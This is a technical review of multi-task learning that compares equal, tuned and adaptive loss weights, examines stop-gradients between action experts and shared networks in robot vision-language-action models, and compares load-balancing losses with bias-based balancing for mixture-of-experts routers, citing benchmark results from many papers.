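Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022) argued in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* that even equal weights are often enough. They compared the plain sum of the losses with PCGrad, MGDA and several other methods that reweight or recombine the tasks' losses or gradients during training. The benchmarks were overlapping handwritten digits, 40 facial attributes in CelebA, street scenes, and Meta-World's simulated robot tasks.

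In the image experiments, Kurin and colleagues made the standard techniques for limiting memorization available to every method. They tuned weight decay separately for each method on faces and street scenes, used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, and kept the version of each network that did best on validation data. On the robot tasks, they rescaled the rewards, stored more past experience for training and penalized large parameters.

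No special optimizer consistently beat the plain sum, not even PCGrad on the robot tasks, where Yu and colleagues had reported its most impressive gains. Kurin and colleagues think the plain sum did badly in Yu and colleagues' comparison because the rewards had not been rescaled.

PCGrad took about 35 times as long as the plain sum on CelebA, because it computes a gradient on all the shared parameters for each of the 40 tasks. On the 50 robot tasks, the plain sum took about 15 hours, while PCGrad, MGDA and another method each took more than a week. Kurin and colleagues ran each method only three times on CelebA, so they could have missed a small difference in accuracy, but such a difference would hardly justify taking 35 times as long.

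They suggest that special optimizers help mainly by discouraging memorization. When they removed the defenses against memorization on CelebA, the plain sum still brought the training loss of every task close to its minimum, so conflict was not preventing the network from learning the tasks. But the network soon began to memorize its training examples. Special optimizers delayed this, much as weight decay did.

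Part of the reason may be that MGDA and PCGrad can stop at points where the total loss is still well above its minimum, which has a similar effect to ending training early. Randomness may also contribute. GradDrop, another method in the comparison, randomly drops parts of the gradients according to whether their signs agree across tasks. A version that ignored the signs gave nearly the same results, so GradDrop's benefit apparently did not come from resolving conflict.

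### Tuned weights and their cost

Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, reached a related conclusion but defended tuned weights rather than equal ones. They trained small models to translate English into two languages at once. They varied the weights by changing the share of training examples from each language pair, using nine shares from 10% to 90%. They tried six learning rates (step sizes) for each share, so drawing one trade-off curve took 54 models.

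With French and Chinese, the special optimizers all ended up at different points on the curve traced by the constant weights, and none produced a better combination of losses. In most runs, the weights that PCGrad, MGDA and GradNorm assigned to the two tasks barely changed during training, so these methods behaved much like constant weights. French and German gave similar results.

With French and Romanian, constant weights did clearly better than the special optimizers, which set the weights close to equal. The Romanian data had about 610,000 sentence pairs and the French data 41 million. On new text, a constant split of about 30 to 70 gave the best result for both languages at once. This case resembles an auxiliary task at its best, because the right weights required no trade-off between the languages.

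On street scenes, the loss for labeling objects was about ten times as large as the loss for estimating distance. Most of the best trade-offs gave labeling a weight below 0.2 out of a total of 1. Xin and colleagues therefore disagree with Kurin and colleagues about equal weights on this benchmark, although both groups found that special optimizers added nothing.

Xin and colleagues attribute the gains reported in earlier papers to poor tuning. They simulated studies that each tried only three learning rates. The best results of these studies varied six to seven times as much as repeated runs with different random seeds, so averaging over seeds does not show that a new method is better. Published errors on CelebA ranged from 8.7% to 10.0% for the plain sum and from 8.3% to 10.8% for MGDA. In Xin and colleagues' own tests, the errors were 9.2% and 9.5%, respectively.

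Xin and colleagues also compared MGDA with using the extra computation to train a larger network. MGDA slowed the translation model's training from 11.5 steps per second to 4.8. A network four times as deep, trained with constant loss weights, ran at 5.5 steps per second and improved the trade-off for every preference between the two languages.

But tuning also takes a lot of compute. Trying five values for one auxiliary weight takes five runs, and trying every combination of five values for three auxiliary weights takes 125. Xin and colleagues call their own grid search "computationally prohibitive", so their result shows that good constant weights exist but doesn't provide a way to find them with little compute.

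### Trade-offs that no weighted sum reaches

Suppose that training can produce only three networks, whose losses on two tasks are (0, 1), (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.6). The third network is Pareto optimal because each of the others is worse on one task, but it never minimizes a weighted sum of the losses. With a weight of w on the first loss and 1 − w on the second, the three totals are 1 − w, w and 0.6. The smaller of w and 1 − w is at most 0.5, so one of the first two networks always has the lowest total.

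Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning*, proved that this problem occurs in linear networks with one shared layer and a head for each task. If the shared layer has at least as many units as there are tasks, every task can reach its lowest loss at once, and any positive weights will achieve this. If it has fewer, the tasks compete for the shared units. Hu and colleagues analyzed networks with a single shared unit and networks with one fewer shared unit than there are tasks. In both cases, weighted sums generally miss some of the efficient trade-offs, especially balanced ones.

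They confirmed this by training networks to predict the forces at three joints of a robot arm through a single shared unit. Across 100,000 random sets of weights, the weighted sum mostly produced networks that did well on only one or two joints. MGDA found balanced solutions that none of those sets had produced.

Other formulas can reach such solutions too. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Smooth Tchebycheff Scalarization for Multi-Objective Optimization*, start from an older rule that minimizes the largest weighted loss. With weights of one half, the largest weighted loss is 0.5 for each unbalanced network and 0.3 for the balanced one, so the balanced network wins. The maximum is hard to minimize by gradient descent because its slope jumps whenever a different loss becomes the largest. Lin and colleagues replace it with

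μ log(exp(w₁L₁/μ) + exp(w₂L₂/μ))

where each L is measured from the lowest value that its task could reach. A small μ keeps the formula close to the maximum. In the three-network example, μ = 0.1 selects the balanced network, but with μ = 1 an unbalanced one wins again.

Hu and colleagues also describe a remedy that keeps the weighted sum but chooses at random between two trained networks for each input. Choosing between the unbalanced networks with equal probability gives average losses of (0.5, 0.5), lower on both tasks than the balanced network's.

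The missing trade-offs matter less when only one task counts. If the primary loss is the first number in each pair, the best network is the one at (0, 1), and a weighted sum can find it. Hu and colleagues proved that in the narrowest case, weighted sums can always reach the best result on any single task. Their condition for reaching every efficient trade-off is also easier to meet with fewer tasks. With one shared unit, the condition is that the signs of some tasks' ideal predictions can be reversed so that no two tasks are negatively correlated. With two tasks, reversing one is always enough. In these linear networks, a weighted sum of one primary and one auxiliary loss can therefore reach every efficient trade-off.

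The theory covers only training losses, so it doesn't show whether a weighted sum is enough for auxiliary objectives. If only the primary training loss mattered, designers could set λ to zero. They add an auxiliary objective to learn faster or to do better on new data. The network at (0.6, 0.6) could be the best of the three on new primary examples, but no weighted sum trained to its minimum would find it. Nonlinear networks may have such solutions even with two losses.

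### The comparisons of 2025 and 2026

Recent benchmarks have narrowed the dispute. The unweighted sum performs relatively poorly on harder problems, but tuned constant weights do about as well as the best specialized optimizers.

*Uniform Loss vs. Specialized Optimization* (Gama and Grassi, 2025) compares a plain sum with a range of specialized optimizers, all of them tuned. The methods performed about equally when the two tasks were alike, such as recognizing two overlapping digits. The specialized optimizers did better when the network had to recognize one digit and redraw the other, when it had three tasks and more classes on street scenes, and when it predicted 11 properties of molecules in the QM9 dataset.

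They then replaced the changing weights with constant ones, which they took from the late stages of a special optimizer's run. Yang, Ikemura and colleagues (2025), in *AutoScale*, instead searched for constant weights in 20 trials per benchmark. The table gives the average change in performance relative to a separate network for each task, with positive numbers meaning improvement:

| Source | Benchmark | Plain sum | Chosen constant weights | Best special optimizer |
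|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gama and Grassi | Digits, two unlike tasks | −9.0% | −3.3% | −2.1% |
| | Street scenes, three tasks | −5.3% | +0.1% | +0.6% |
| | Molecules, 11 tasks | −135.7% | −53.7% | −53.6% |
| Yang and colleagues | Driving, two tasks | −1.1% | +0.4% | −0.6% |
| | Street scenes, three tasks | −10.6% | +1.4% | +0.9% |
| | Indoor scenes, three tasks | −1.0% | +6.7% | +6.4% |

Gama and Grassi's results suggest that changing the weights during training contributes little, since freezing them lowers performance by about one percentage point at most. But they still used a special optimizer to get those constant weights. Constant weights could also be unstable. On the molecules, one set gave results between about −50% and −95% in different runs. Yang and colleagues report the best of their 20 trials, which overstates how well the search works if they used the same scores to choose that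 trial.

Such a search can take a lot of compute. One run on the driving data took 156 hours, so 20 trials take 3,120 hours. Yang and colleagues propose AutoScale, which instead estimates the weights during the first fifth of a run and then keeps them constant. Its best version came within 1.4 points of the searched weights on all three benchmarks, and each step took 18% to 52% longer than with the plain sum.

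Their experiments also suggest that good weights make the tasks' gradients similar in length. Among 19 sets of weights tested on street scenes, those that did this gave better results. But aiming for similar lengths doesn't guarantee better results. GradNorm, which is designed to balance gradient lengths, scored about the same as the plain sum on the driving and indoor data and slightly worse on street scenes.

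Gama and Grassi attribute the advantage of special optimizers to interference, which they measure by the average cosine between each task's gradient and the mean gradient. This average was about 0.7 in the two-task problems, where the plain sum did well, 0.45 on street scenes with three tasks, and 0.3 on the molecules, with eleven. However, like the conflict measure that Mueller and colleagues used, it falls as tasks are added, even when no gradients conflict. Equal-length gradients at right angles would give about the same values for two and eleven tasks.

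The newest papers on special optimizers mostly leave out tuned weights. *Delve into the Applicability of Advanced Optimizers for Multi-Task Learning* (Zhou, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports large gains over the equal-weight sum. On street scenes with two tasks, the sum was 22.6% worse than separate networks, PCGrad was 18.2% worse and uncertainty weighting was 5.9% worse, while the paper's best method was 3.1% better. That method is close to a plain sum, but it gives somewhat more weight to gradients that agree with the average and passes the result to Muon, an optimizer that evens out the strength of an update across directions. The main comparison does not include a plain or tuned sum trained with Muon, so we can't tell from it how much of the gain comes from Muon alone.

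Their figures also show how unreliable such comparisons remain. In the main comparison on street scenes, the optimizer Nash-MTL is 6.8% worse than separate networks and MGDA is 44.1% worse. In another experiment on the same data, using Adam, Nash-MTL is 24.9% worse and MGDA is 7.3% worse, which reverses their order, although the settings may differ.

*MOON* (2026) lists 12 methods for comparison, including a weighted sum, but does not describe any of them as a search over weights. *The Double Dilemma in Multi-Task Radiology Report Generation* compares its optimizer with seven others at their default settings. Default settings can make comparisons misleading, as *NTKMTL* (2025) found on the molecule benchmark. The code shared by earlier papers reduced the learning rate too quickly, so training stopped too early. Correcting this improved the results of uncertainty weighting and several newer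 methods relative to separate networks, while the results of the equal-weight sum and PCGrad barely changed.

Nearly all of these comparisons average over tasks, which can lead to the wrong choice of method when only one task matters. In Gama and Grassi's digit experiment, CAGrad had the best average, though it was 1.7% worse than a separate network at recognizing a digit and 2.6% worse at redrawing one. The plain sum was 16.9% worse at redrawing but only 1.0% worse at recognition. If recognition were the primary task and redrawing an auxiliary one, the plain sum would be better than CAGrad, and training on recognition alone would beat both.

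Equal weights can also look good on average while harming the task that matters. In *Multi-Task Learning for Heterogeneous Prediction from Video Game State with Transfer Learning* (2026), joint training with equal weights improved most predictions about a game in progress but lowered the AUC for predicting the winner from 0.835 to 0.821.

Jiang and colleagues' comparison on photographs and house numbers is the most direct evidence on auxiliary tasks, which Gama and Grassi did not test. In that comparison, a search over constant weights did better than equal weights, GradNorm and the cosine rule, and ForkMerge did slightly better still. With a single auxiliary objective, the search covers only one weight and can include zero, so avoiding tuning is a much weaker reason to use a special optimizer than it is with 11 or 40 tasks.

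## In robot models, should a component's loss train the shared network?

Even a well-chosen weighted sum lets the auxiliary loss change the shared network. Engineers can instead block that influence, so that a loss trains only its own component. Robot researchers have tested this choice because many of their models combine a large pretrained network with a new component that has a separate loss.

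A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements for a robot. Developers start with a vision-language network that has already learned to answer questions about pictures by training on images and text from the web. They then train it on demonstrations of the robot doing various tasks.

In the simplest design, the network outputs movements as tokens, much as it outputs words, but this is slow. *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (Driess, Springenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that one such model needs about 750 milliseconds to produce one second of movement. Many recent models therefore add an action expert, a smaller network that reads the vision-language network's internal states and outputs a short sequence of precise movements.

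The action expert usually learns by flow matching. Training mixes a demonstrated movement a with random noise ε,

a_t = t a + (1 − t) ε

where t is between 0 and 1. The expert sees this mixture and predicts a − ε, the direction from the noise to the movement. The action loss is the squared error of that prediction. To move the robot, the expert starts from pure noise and follows its own predictions for about ten small steps.

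### What a stop-gradient does

Write H for the internal states that the expert reads, θ for the parameters of the shared vision-language network and φ for those of the expert. The action loss depends on θ only through H, so

gradient for θ = (slope of the loss with respect to H) × (slope of H with respect to θ)

A stop-gradient, written sg(H), passes H forward unchanged but treats it as a constant when training computes gradients. This sets the second factor to zero. The expert still receives the same states and learns from its loss, but that loss no longer changes θ.

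For example, suppose H is θ, the expert outputs φH, and the correct output is 10. With θ = 2 and φ = 3, the output is 6 and the loss is 16. The gradient is −16 for φ and −24 for θ, so a training step raises both. With a stop-gradient, the gradient for φ is still −16, but the gradient for θ is 0.

The same example shows why a new expert might disrupt a pretrained network. The gradient for θ contains φ as a factor, and φ starts at a random value. If φ started at −3, the gradient for θ would be 96 and training would lower θ instead of raising it, even though the correct output is the same.

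A stop-gradient is not the same as freezing the shared network, because other losses can still train it. It is also blunter than projection, which removes only the part of a gradient that opposes another. The table shows two ways in which robot researchers have used it, one on the action loss and one on an auxiliary loss:

| Stop-gradient on | Loss | Updates without it | Updates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
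| Action loss | Action loss | Expert and shared network | Expert only |
| | Text and action-token loss | Shared network | Shared network |
| Auxiliary loss | Auxiliary loss | Auxiliary head and shared network | Auxiliary head only |
| | Action loss | Expert and shared network | Expert and shared network |

### Blocking an auxiliary loss

An, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a stop-gradient on an auxiliary loss in *Wiring Matters*. They added a head to a robot model with a 2-billion-parameter vision-language network and trained the head to predict where the gripper would next touch something. The labels required no human work because a simulator could replay each demonstration and record the contacts. The action loss trained the whole model in every version.

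With a stop-gradient, the head can't affect the robot through the shared network. An and colleagues therefore added a "bridge", a learned layer that feeds one of the head's intermediate features to the action expert. They tested the models on LIBERO, a set of simulated robot tasks in four groups, with 500 trials per group. The table shows success rates:

| Model | Object | Spatial | Goal | Long | Average |
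|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No contact head | 98.0% | 98.6% | 90.6% | 85.2% | 93.1% |
| Contact head, no stop-gradient | 100.0% | 92.0% | 62.0% | 88.0% | 85.5% |
| Contact head, stop-gradient | 98.8% | 98.4% | 96.2% | 91.4% | 96.2% |

Most of the harm occurred on the Goal tasks, which depend most on the instruction because the scene alone doesn't reveal what the robot should do. An and colleagues conclude that the contact loss damaged the network's ability to connect instructions to objects. The results fit this explanation, but they inferred the damage from task success and didn't test language understanding separately.

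The size of the harm is uncertain. The run without a stop-gradient used a preliminary version of the setup, and each result comes from a single training run. In other preliminary experiments, success on the Goal tasks fell even further, from 94% to below 32%. An and colleagues don't report trying smaller loss weights without the stop-gradient, so the harm could be weak negative transfer that a lower λ would have fixed.

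The stop-gradient prevented the harm, but most of the improvement over the model without a head also depended on the action expert using the head's feature from the start. When the bridge's weights started at zero, average success was only 93.6% or 93.8%, depending on the bridge's design. Starting them at random values raised it to 95.8% or 96.2%.

### Blocking the action loss

Driess and colleagues at the robotics company Physical Intelligence put the stop-gradient on the action loss itself. Their earlier model, π0, had no stop-gradient and often ignored instructions. When told to put away a spoon, for example, it picked up a piece of trash. They suspected that gradients from the new action expert were damaging what the vision-language network had learned from the web. In *Are Foundation Models the Route to Full-Stack Transfer in Robotics?*, Stulp, Bustamante and colleagues (2026) compare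 this to a tennis player who practices a backhand and becomes worse at understanding the coach.

Blocking the action loss also keeps the shared network from learning anything from it about controlling a robot. Freezing the network had the same drawback, and a model with a frozen network never succeeded at folding shirts. Driess and colleagues therefore also trained the shared network to predict the demonstrated movements as discrete action tokens. The robot doesn't use these tokens when it moves. Predicting them only helps the network form internal states that the expert can use. Driess and colleagues call a stop-gradient sensible "if and only if" the network also learns to predict actions in this way.

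The full method, Knowledge Insulation, combines the stop-gradient and action tokens with continued training on web images and text. On a table-clearing task, π0 needed 7.5 times as many training steps to reach similar performance. On real tabletop tasks called DROID, Knowledge Insulation scored 0.55, compared with 0.49 for π0 and 0.45 for π0-FAST, a model that outputs only action tokens. Each score had a margin of 0.09, so these differences could be due to chance. On LIBERO, a fine-tuned version did about as well as π0 on the Goal tasks (95.6% and 95.8%) and the Long tasks (85.8% and 85.2%).

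But π0 had neither action tokens nor web data, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of the stop-gradient. The action tokens probably explain the faster training, since π0-FAST learned about as quickly as the full method.

Joint training is a fairer comparison because it used the same losses without the stop-gradient. Knowledge Insulation did better, but the evidence is limited. Physical Intelligence's *VLAs that Train Fast, Run Fast, and Generalize Better* (2025) gives p-values of 0.083 for folding shirts and 0.049 for putting items in a drawer in an unfamiliar place, with ten attempts per model on each task. Jointly trained models also followed instructions well in several tests when training included web data, so the web data may provide much of the same protection.

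Other developers have adopted the method. In *LabVLA*, for example, Ren, Liu and colleagues (2026) first trained a network on action tokens, then added an action expert behind a stop-gradient to control laboratory robots.

### The opposite result

Ryan Yu, Pushi Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Wall-OSS-0.5 Technical Report*, found that a stop-gradient on the action loss made their robot much worse. They work at the company X Square Robot and trained a 4-billion-parameter model with the same kinds of losses as Knowledge Insulation: an action loss, an action-token loss, and a loss on images and text. They compared four training methods on five real tasks, scoring how much of each task the robot completed:

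| Training method | Average task progress |
|---|---|
| All losses, no stop-gradient | 57.0% |
| All losses, stop-gradient at first and then removed | 49.6% |
| No action tokens, no stop-gradient | 36.6% |
| All losses, stop-gradient throughout | 31.9% |

With the stop-gradient in place throughout training, the action loss fell more slowly and ended higher, so the expert fitted the demonstrations less well. The stop-gradient also did very little to protect the model's ability to answer questions about images, since all four methods scored close together on them and the stop-gradient was only slightly ahead.

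Gradient measurements suggest why the shared network needed so little protection from the action loss. The gradients of the action loss and the action-token loss tended to agree, and the gradient of the image-and-text loss was nearly at right angles to both. After early training, the action loss also supplied only about 5% of the update to the shared network.

Surprisingly, removing such a small share lowered task progress by 25 points. The action loss may matter more early in training, when its share is larger. It may also carry details about precise movement that the tokens leave out. The experiments do not distinguish between these explanations, though removing the stop-gradient partway through training recovered most of the lost performance.

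The released model lost some of its earlier ability to answer questions about everyday photographs. Its score on that test fell from 59.2% to 44.2%, while its score for locating objects in the robot's view rose from 9.0% to 30.8%. The *Wall-OSS-0.5 Technical Report* also describes pilot runs in which the action-token loss substantially reduced image-understanding scores when training included too little text about robot scenes. Training on action tokens is meant to keep a stop-gradient from hurting the robot's performance, but it can damage what the network learned earlier.

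### Separating gradient flow from action tokens

The two companies used different starting networks, data and training settings, so we can't tell from their results why the stop-gradient helped in one case and hurt in the other. In *Should the Action Expert Train the VLM?*, Hancock, Li and colleagues (2026) tested gradient flow and action tokens separately by training four versions of a driving model, one for each combination of stop-gradient on the action loss (with or without) and action tokens (with or without). All four versions also trained on images and text.

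They first used an open-loop test, in which the model predicts the car's path in recorded scenes but its predictions don't affect what happens next. The error is the average distance between the predicted and actual positions over 6.4 seconds. Without action tokens, letting the gradient through reduced this error by about 26% in ordinary scenes and 24% in unusual ones. With action tokens, letting the gradient through made little difference, and the stop-gradient did slightly better in ordinary scenes.

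In the closed-loop test, the model drove a simulated car, so each decision affected what it saw next. Hancock and colleagues ran each version five times in 827 scenes and measured the share of the route it completed. They also repeated the experiment with different training orders, because other developers often train one part before the other:

| Training order | Tokens, stop-gradient | Tokens, no stop-gradient | No tokens, stop-gradient | No tokens, no stop-gradient |
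|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both parts together | 0.600 | 0.703 | 0.425 | 0.601 |
| Shared network first | 0.648 | 0.646 | 0.555 | 0.587 |
| Action expert first | 0.597 | 0.625 | 0.538 | 0.604 |

When both parts trained together, letting the action gradient into the shared network raised route progress by about 17% with action tokens and about 40% without them. Either the action gradient or the action tokens alone gave progress of about 0.60, and using both gave 0.70. The two signals are therefore partial substitutes, but in this case the network benefited from having both, a benefit that did not appear in the open-loop test.

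The results also cast doubt on the idea that a randomly initialized expert is the main danger. If it were, letting the gradient through should help more after the expert has trained. But with action tokens, letting the gradient through raised progress by 0.103 when both parts started training together and by only 0.028 when the expert trained first. The comparison isn't exact, because the shared network received a third fewer updates in the second case.

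Hancock and colleagues found no consistent sign that the stop-gradient protected language ability either. The driving model writes a short explanation before it acts, and an automatic judge compared these explanations with reference answers. In ordinary scenes, when both parts trained together with action tokens, 64.7% of explanations passed with a stop-gradient and 64.9% passed without one. Without action tokens, the figures were 56.6% and 63.5%. But explaining a driving decision is a narrow test of a vision-language network's knowledge. About half of the training batches also contained images and text, which may already have protected language ability.

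They repeated the experiment with two models that control simulated robot arms, a rebuilt version of Physical Intelligence's π0.5 and a model called MolmoAct2. The table shows average progress on three tasks:

| Training | π0.5 version | MolmoAct2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens, stop-gradient | 19.5% | 22.0% |
| Tokens, no stop-gradient | 30.7% | 24.3% |
| No tokens, stop-gradient | 10.3% | 14.5% |
| No tokens, no stop-gradient | 32.9% | 36.5% |

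Again, letting the gradient through helped most in versions without action tokens, but here the best versions were among them. In MolmoAct2, adding the token loss without a stop-gradient lowered progress from 36.5% to 24.3%, which may be negative transfer. Hancock and colleagues trained each version only once, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

Training with a stop-gradient and no action tokens gave the least progress in every closed-loop comparison. Hancock and colleagues list two driving models, Qwen-Drive-1.0 and UniDriveVLA, that nevertheless use no action tokens and either block the action gradient or freeze the shared network.

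### Which goal counts as primary?

Much of the apparent disagreement arises because An and colleagues blocked an auxiliary loss, while the other researchers blocked the loss for the robot's main task. In the contact experiment, the action loss still trained the whole model, so the stop-gradient removed no training signal needed for the primary task. In the other experiments, the stop-gradient was meant to protect abilities the network already had, at the risk of making the network less useful to the action expert. Whether that is worthwhile depends on whether those abilities need this protection and how well action tokens replace the missing gradient.

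Gradient conflict is symmetrical, so measuring it doesn't show which loss to block. The designers have to decide whether the action loss or language ability is primary.

That decision is difficult because following instructions is part of the robot's job. A robot that smoothly picks up trash when someone asked for a spoon has failed. The action loss may not penalize this failure much during training, because a model can often guess the demonstrated task from the scene without using the instruction. Driess and colleagues think such correlations between scene and task explain why even their insulated model sometimes ignored instructions. The action loss is therefore a proxy for what the designers want, and preserving language ability can serve the primary goal even if it makes the action loss harder to reduce.

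An and colleagues found a related problem when they gave a robot model the correct contact locations as an extra input image. Average success fell from 94.0% to 88.3%, mostly because of lower success on the Goal and Long tasks. They think the extra image gave the model a shortcut that competed with the instruction. If so, a model can learn to rely too little on instructions even without a harmful auxiliary gradient.

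Whether to use a stop-gradient also depends on the performance measure. In Hancock and colleagues' driving model with action tokens, when the shared network trained first, removing the stop-gradient barely changed route progress but raised the at-fault collision rate from 7.6% to 11.7%. When the action expert trained first, removing the stop-gradient raised route progress from 0.597 to 0.625 and the at-fault collision rate from 6.1% to 9.7%. In that second case, designers would let the gradient through only if they cared more about progress than about avoiding collisions.

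## Do routers, early exits and value functions show the same harm?

In the robot models, an action loss could damage the shared network or teach it something it needed, and the experiments disagreed about which effect was larger. The same question applies to routers in language models, early exits in image classifiers, and value functions in reinforcement learning, because each has its own objective. All three can make the main result worse, but to different degrees and for different reasons. The router's objective usually does little harm. The greatest harm comes from a way of training image classifiers in which no parameter receives two competing gradients.

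### Why routers have a loss of their own

A mixture-of-experts model replaces some of a network's large blocks with many smaller ones, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), each of these layers in the largest DeepSeek-V4 model has 384 experts and uses six per token, so only 49 billion of the model's 1.6 trillion parameters are active at a time. The router is a small set of weights that scores every expert for each token and picks the highest-scoring few.

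A router trained only on the language-modeling loss tends to collapse onto a few experts. The experts it picks early get more training, which makes the router more likely to pick them again. Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues (2024), in *OLMoE*, saw this when they trained a model without load balancing. In the first layer, the router sent every token to a single expert and later began to use a second. The others were "dead weights" that took up memory. Collapse also slows the model, because the experts usually sit on different chips and the layer has to wait for the busiest one.

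The usual remedy is a load-balancing loss, which Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*, write as

L_balance = α (f₁P₁ + f₂P₂ + … + f_N P_N)

Here N is the number of experts and α is the loss weight. The load f_i is the number of tokens expert i receives, divided by the number it would receive under an equal split. P_i is the expert's average routing score. Since f_i comes from counting tokens, it has no gradient, and the loss can change the routing only through the scores.

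Suppose the scores for a token are probabilities p₁ to p_N that add up to 1. The slope of the balancing loss with respect to expert j's raw score, before the conversion to probabilities, is then proportional to

p_j (f_j − f̄), where f̄ = p₁f₁ + … + p_N f_N

With two experts, one of which receives 80% of the tokens, the loads are 1.6 and 0.4. For a token that the router assigns to the busy expert with probability 0.9, f̄ is 1.48, and the slopes are 0.108 for the busy expert and −0.108 for the other. A training step therefore lowers the busy expert's score and raises the other's. This calculation does not depend on which expert predicts the next token better. If the busy expert predicts it better, the language-modeling gradient pushes the same router weights the other way, and the two objectives conflict.

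Even so, Muennighoff and colleagues found that the balancing loss helped. After only a few billion tokens, training and validation loss were both lower with it than without it. They tried only the common weight of 0.01. They suspect that the balancing loss keeps experts from specializing, because it forces the model to use all of them about equally.

### Balancing without a gradient

Wang and colleagues, who developed their method at DeepSeek, tried weights from 0 to 0.01. Small weights let the routing collapse, and large ones made the model noticeably worse at language modeling. They therefore dropped the loss and added a bias b_i to each expert's score instead. After every batch, they adjusted it by a fixed step u, usually 0.001:

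b_i ← b_i + u × sign(average load − load of expert i)

The bias affects only which experts the router picks, not how much each chosen expert contributes to the output, and no gradient flows through it. In a model with 1 billion parameters, the busiest expert received 72% more tokens than average with the balancing loss (α = 0.001) but only 4% more with the bias. Language modeling improved much less, with perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token) falling from 9.56 to 9.50, or 0.6%.

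This result is compatible with the one from *OLMoE*, because Muennighoff and colleagues compared the balancing loss with no balancing, while Wang and colleagues compared it with another balancing method. Together, the experiments suggest that a router needs some pressure toward balance, but this pressure doesn't have to come from a gradient.

Han and Zhong (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, explain why such a simple rule can work. They treat routing as an assignment problem in which every expert must get the same number of tokens and the total routing score should be as high as possible. The bias lowers the scores of overloaded experts and raises those of underloaded ones, and each token then goes to the experts with the highest adjusted scores. If the original scores stay fixed and the bias changes in small enough steps,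 every expert's load eventually comes within N − 1 tokens of the target and stays there. In real training the original scores keep changing, so Han and Zhong prove a weaker result for that case, about average performance over time.

The table adds comparisons of the two methods from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts* (Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva, 2026) and *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (Teng, Li and Wen, 2026). Lower numbers are better except for accuracy.

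| Source | Total parameters | Measure | Balancing loss | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 1 billion | Perplexity | 9.56 | 9.50 |
| | 3 billion | Perplexity | 7.97 | 7.92 |
| *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* | 16 billion | Bits per byte of text | 0.727 | 0.724 |
| | 229 billion | Bits per byte of text | 0.656 | 0.652 |
| Ahrac and colleagues | 1 billion | Perplexity | 20.54 | 20.40 |
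| Han and Zhong | 1 billion | Loss per token | 3.690 | 3.654 |
| Teng and colleagues | 0.7 billion | Average accuracy | 54.0% | 50.8% |
| | 10.3 billion | Average accuracy | 66.3% | 64.3% |

The bias method usually performs slightly better, but Teng and colleagues found the opposite. Poor tuning of the step size doesn't obviously explain their result, since a step ten times as large gave nearly the same accuracy in their smaller model, and they tuned the step size separately for the larger one. But they used these runs as baselines for their own method, which gives more weight to experts with high losses.

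Han and Zhong's result is also odd because, of the balancing weights they tried from 0.0001 to 10, the best was 1, a hundred times the value that had noticeably harmed Wang and colleagues' model. One possible reason is that Han and Zhong trained on about 26 billion tokens drawn from only about 100 million words, so each model saw the same text roughly 200 times. A strong balancing loss may have limited memorization, much as weight decay does.

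The largest comparison suggests that the choice matters little. Li, Rothermel and colleagues (2026), in *Slicing and Dicing*, trained more than 2,000 language models and varied the balancing weight and the bias step along with the number and size of the experts. With up to 128 experts, no balancing setting was clearly best. With more, the bias method did worse. Li and colleagues suspect that a step of 0.001 is then too coarse, which is plausible because the average routing probability among 512 experts is only about 0.002. (Their text and one of their figure captions disagree about which setting was worst.)

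### Is the gradient to blame?

Wang and colleagues attribute the harm to "interference gradients" from the balancing loss. An experiment in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* points to a different cause. The usual DeepSeek balancing loss applies to each sequence of text separately, so even a sequence that consists entirely of computer code has to spread its tokens over all the experts. The bias method balances only the whole batch, in which some experts can handle mostly code and others mostly prose. To separate these effects, the DeepSeek team tried a balancing loss that also applied to the whole batch:

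| Balancing method | Validation loss, 1 billion parameters | Validation loss, 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on each sequence | 2.258 | 2.085 |
| Loss on each batch | 2.253 | 2.080 |
| Bias | 2.253 | 2.080 |

The batch-wise loss did as well as the bias, even though it still sent a gradient through the router. Wang and colleagues' balancing loss also applied to each sequence, and their perplexities imply a gap of 0.006, close to the 0.005 found here. Most of the harm they observed may therefore have come from the overly strict requirement to balance each sequence, rather than from using a gradient.

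Ahrac and colleagues nevertheless found that the gradient changes the router a great deal. For each token, the language-modeling loss updates the router weights of only the experts that process it. Each update is a multiple of the token's internal state, so an expert's router weights come to summarize the tokens it has handled. The balancing loss updates every expert's router weights on every token. Because the internal states have something in common on average, these updates can pull all the router weights in the same direction.

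They measured this in two models with 1 billion parameters. At three layers, the average cosine similarity between different experts' router weights was 0.63, 0.63 and 0.57 with the balancing loss, compared with 0.32, 0.18 and 0.13 with the bias. The perplexity differed by only 0.7%. Their balancing loss applied to batches, so the scope of the requirement may not explain all of the harm. But the same run included a second auxiliary loss that penalizes large router scores, and it could have contributed to either difference.

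Another of their experiments suggests why such a large change in the router does so little harm to the language model. They replaced the learned router with a running average of the tokens each expert had processed, and sent each new token to the experts with the most similar averages. This router had no trained weights, but perplexity on the training data was only 2.6% higher than with the learned router and bias. Much of what a router learns therefore seems easy to replace.

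### What developers do now

Most developers who use the bias also keep a weak balancing loss on each sequence. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V3 and V4 both use one with a weight of 0.0001 to prevent extreme imbalance within a sequence, contrary to the common belief that V3 had no balancing loss. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a weight of 0.0005, and *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) gives 0.001. When Ahrac and colleagues combined the bias with a weak balancing loss, perplexity on the training data was 15.03, compared with 15.01 for the bias alone and 15.09 for the full balancing loss. The ordinary loss is still widely used, however, and *φ-Balancing for Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) calls it the dominant approach.

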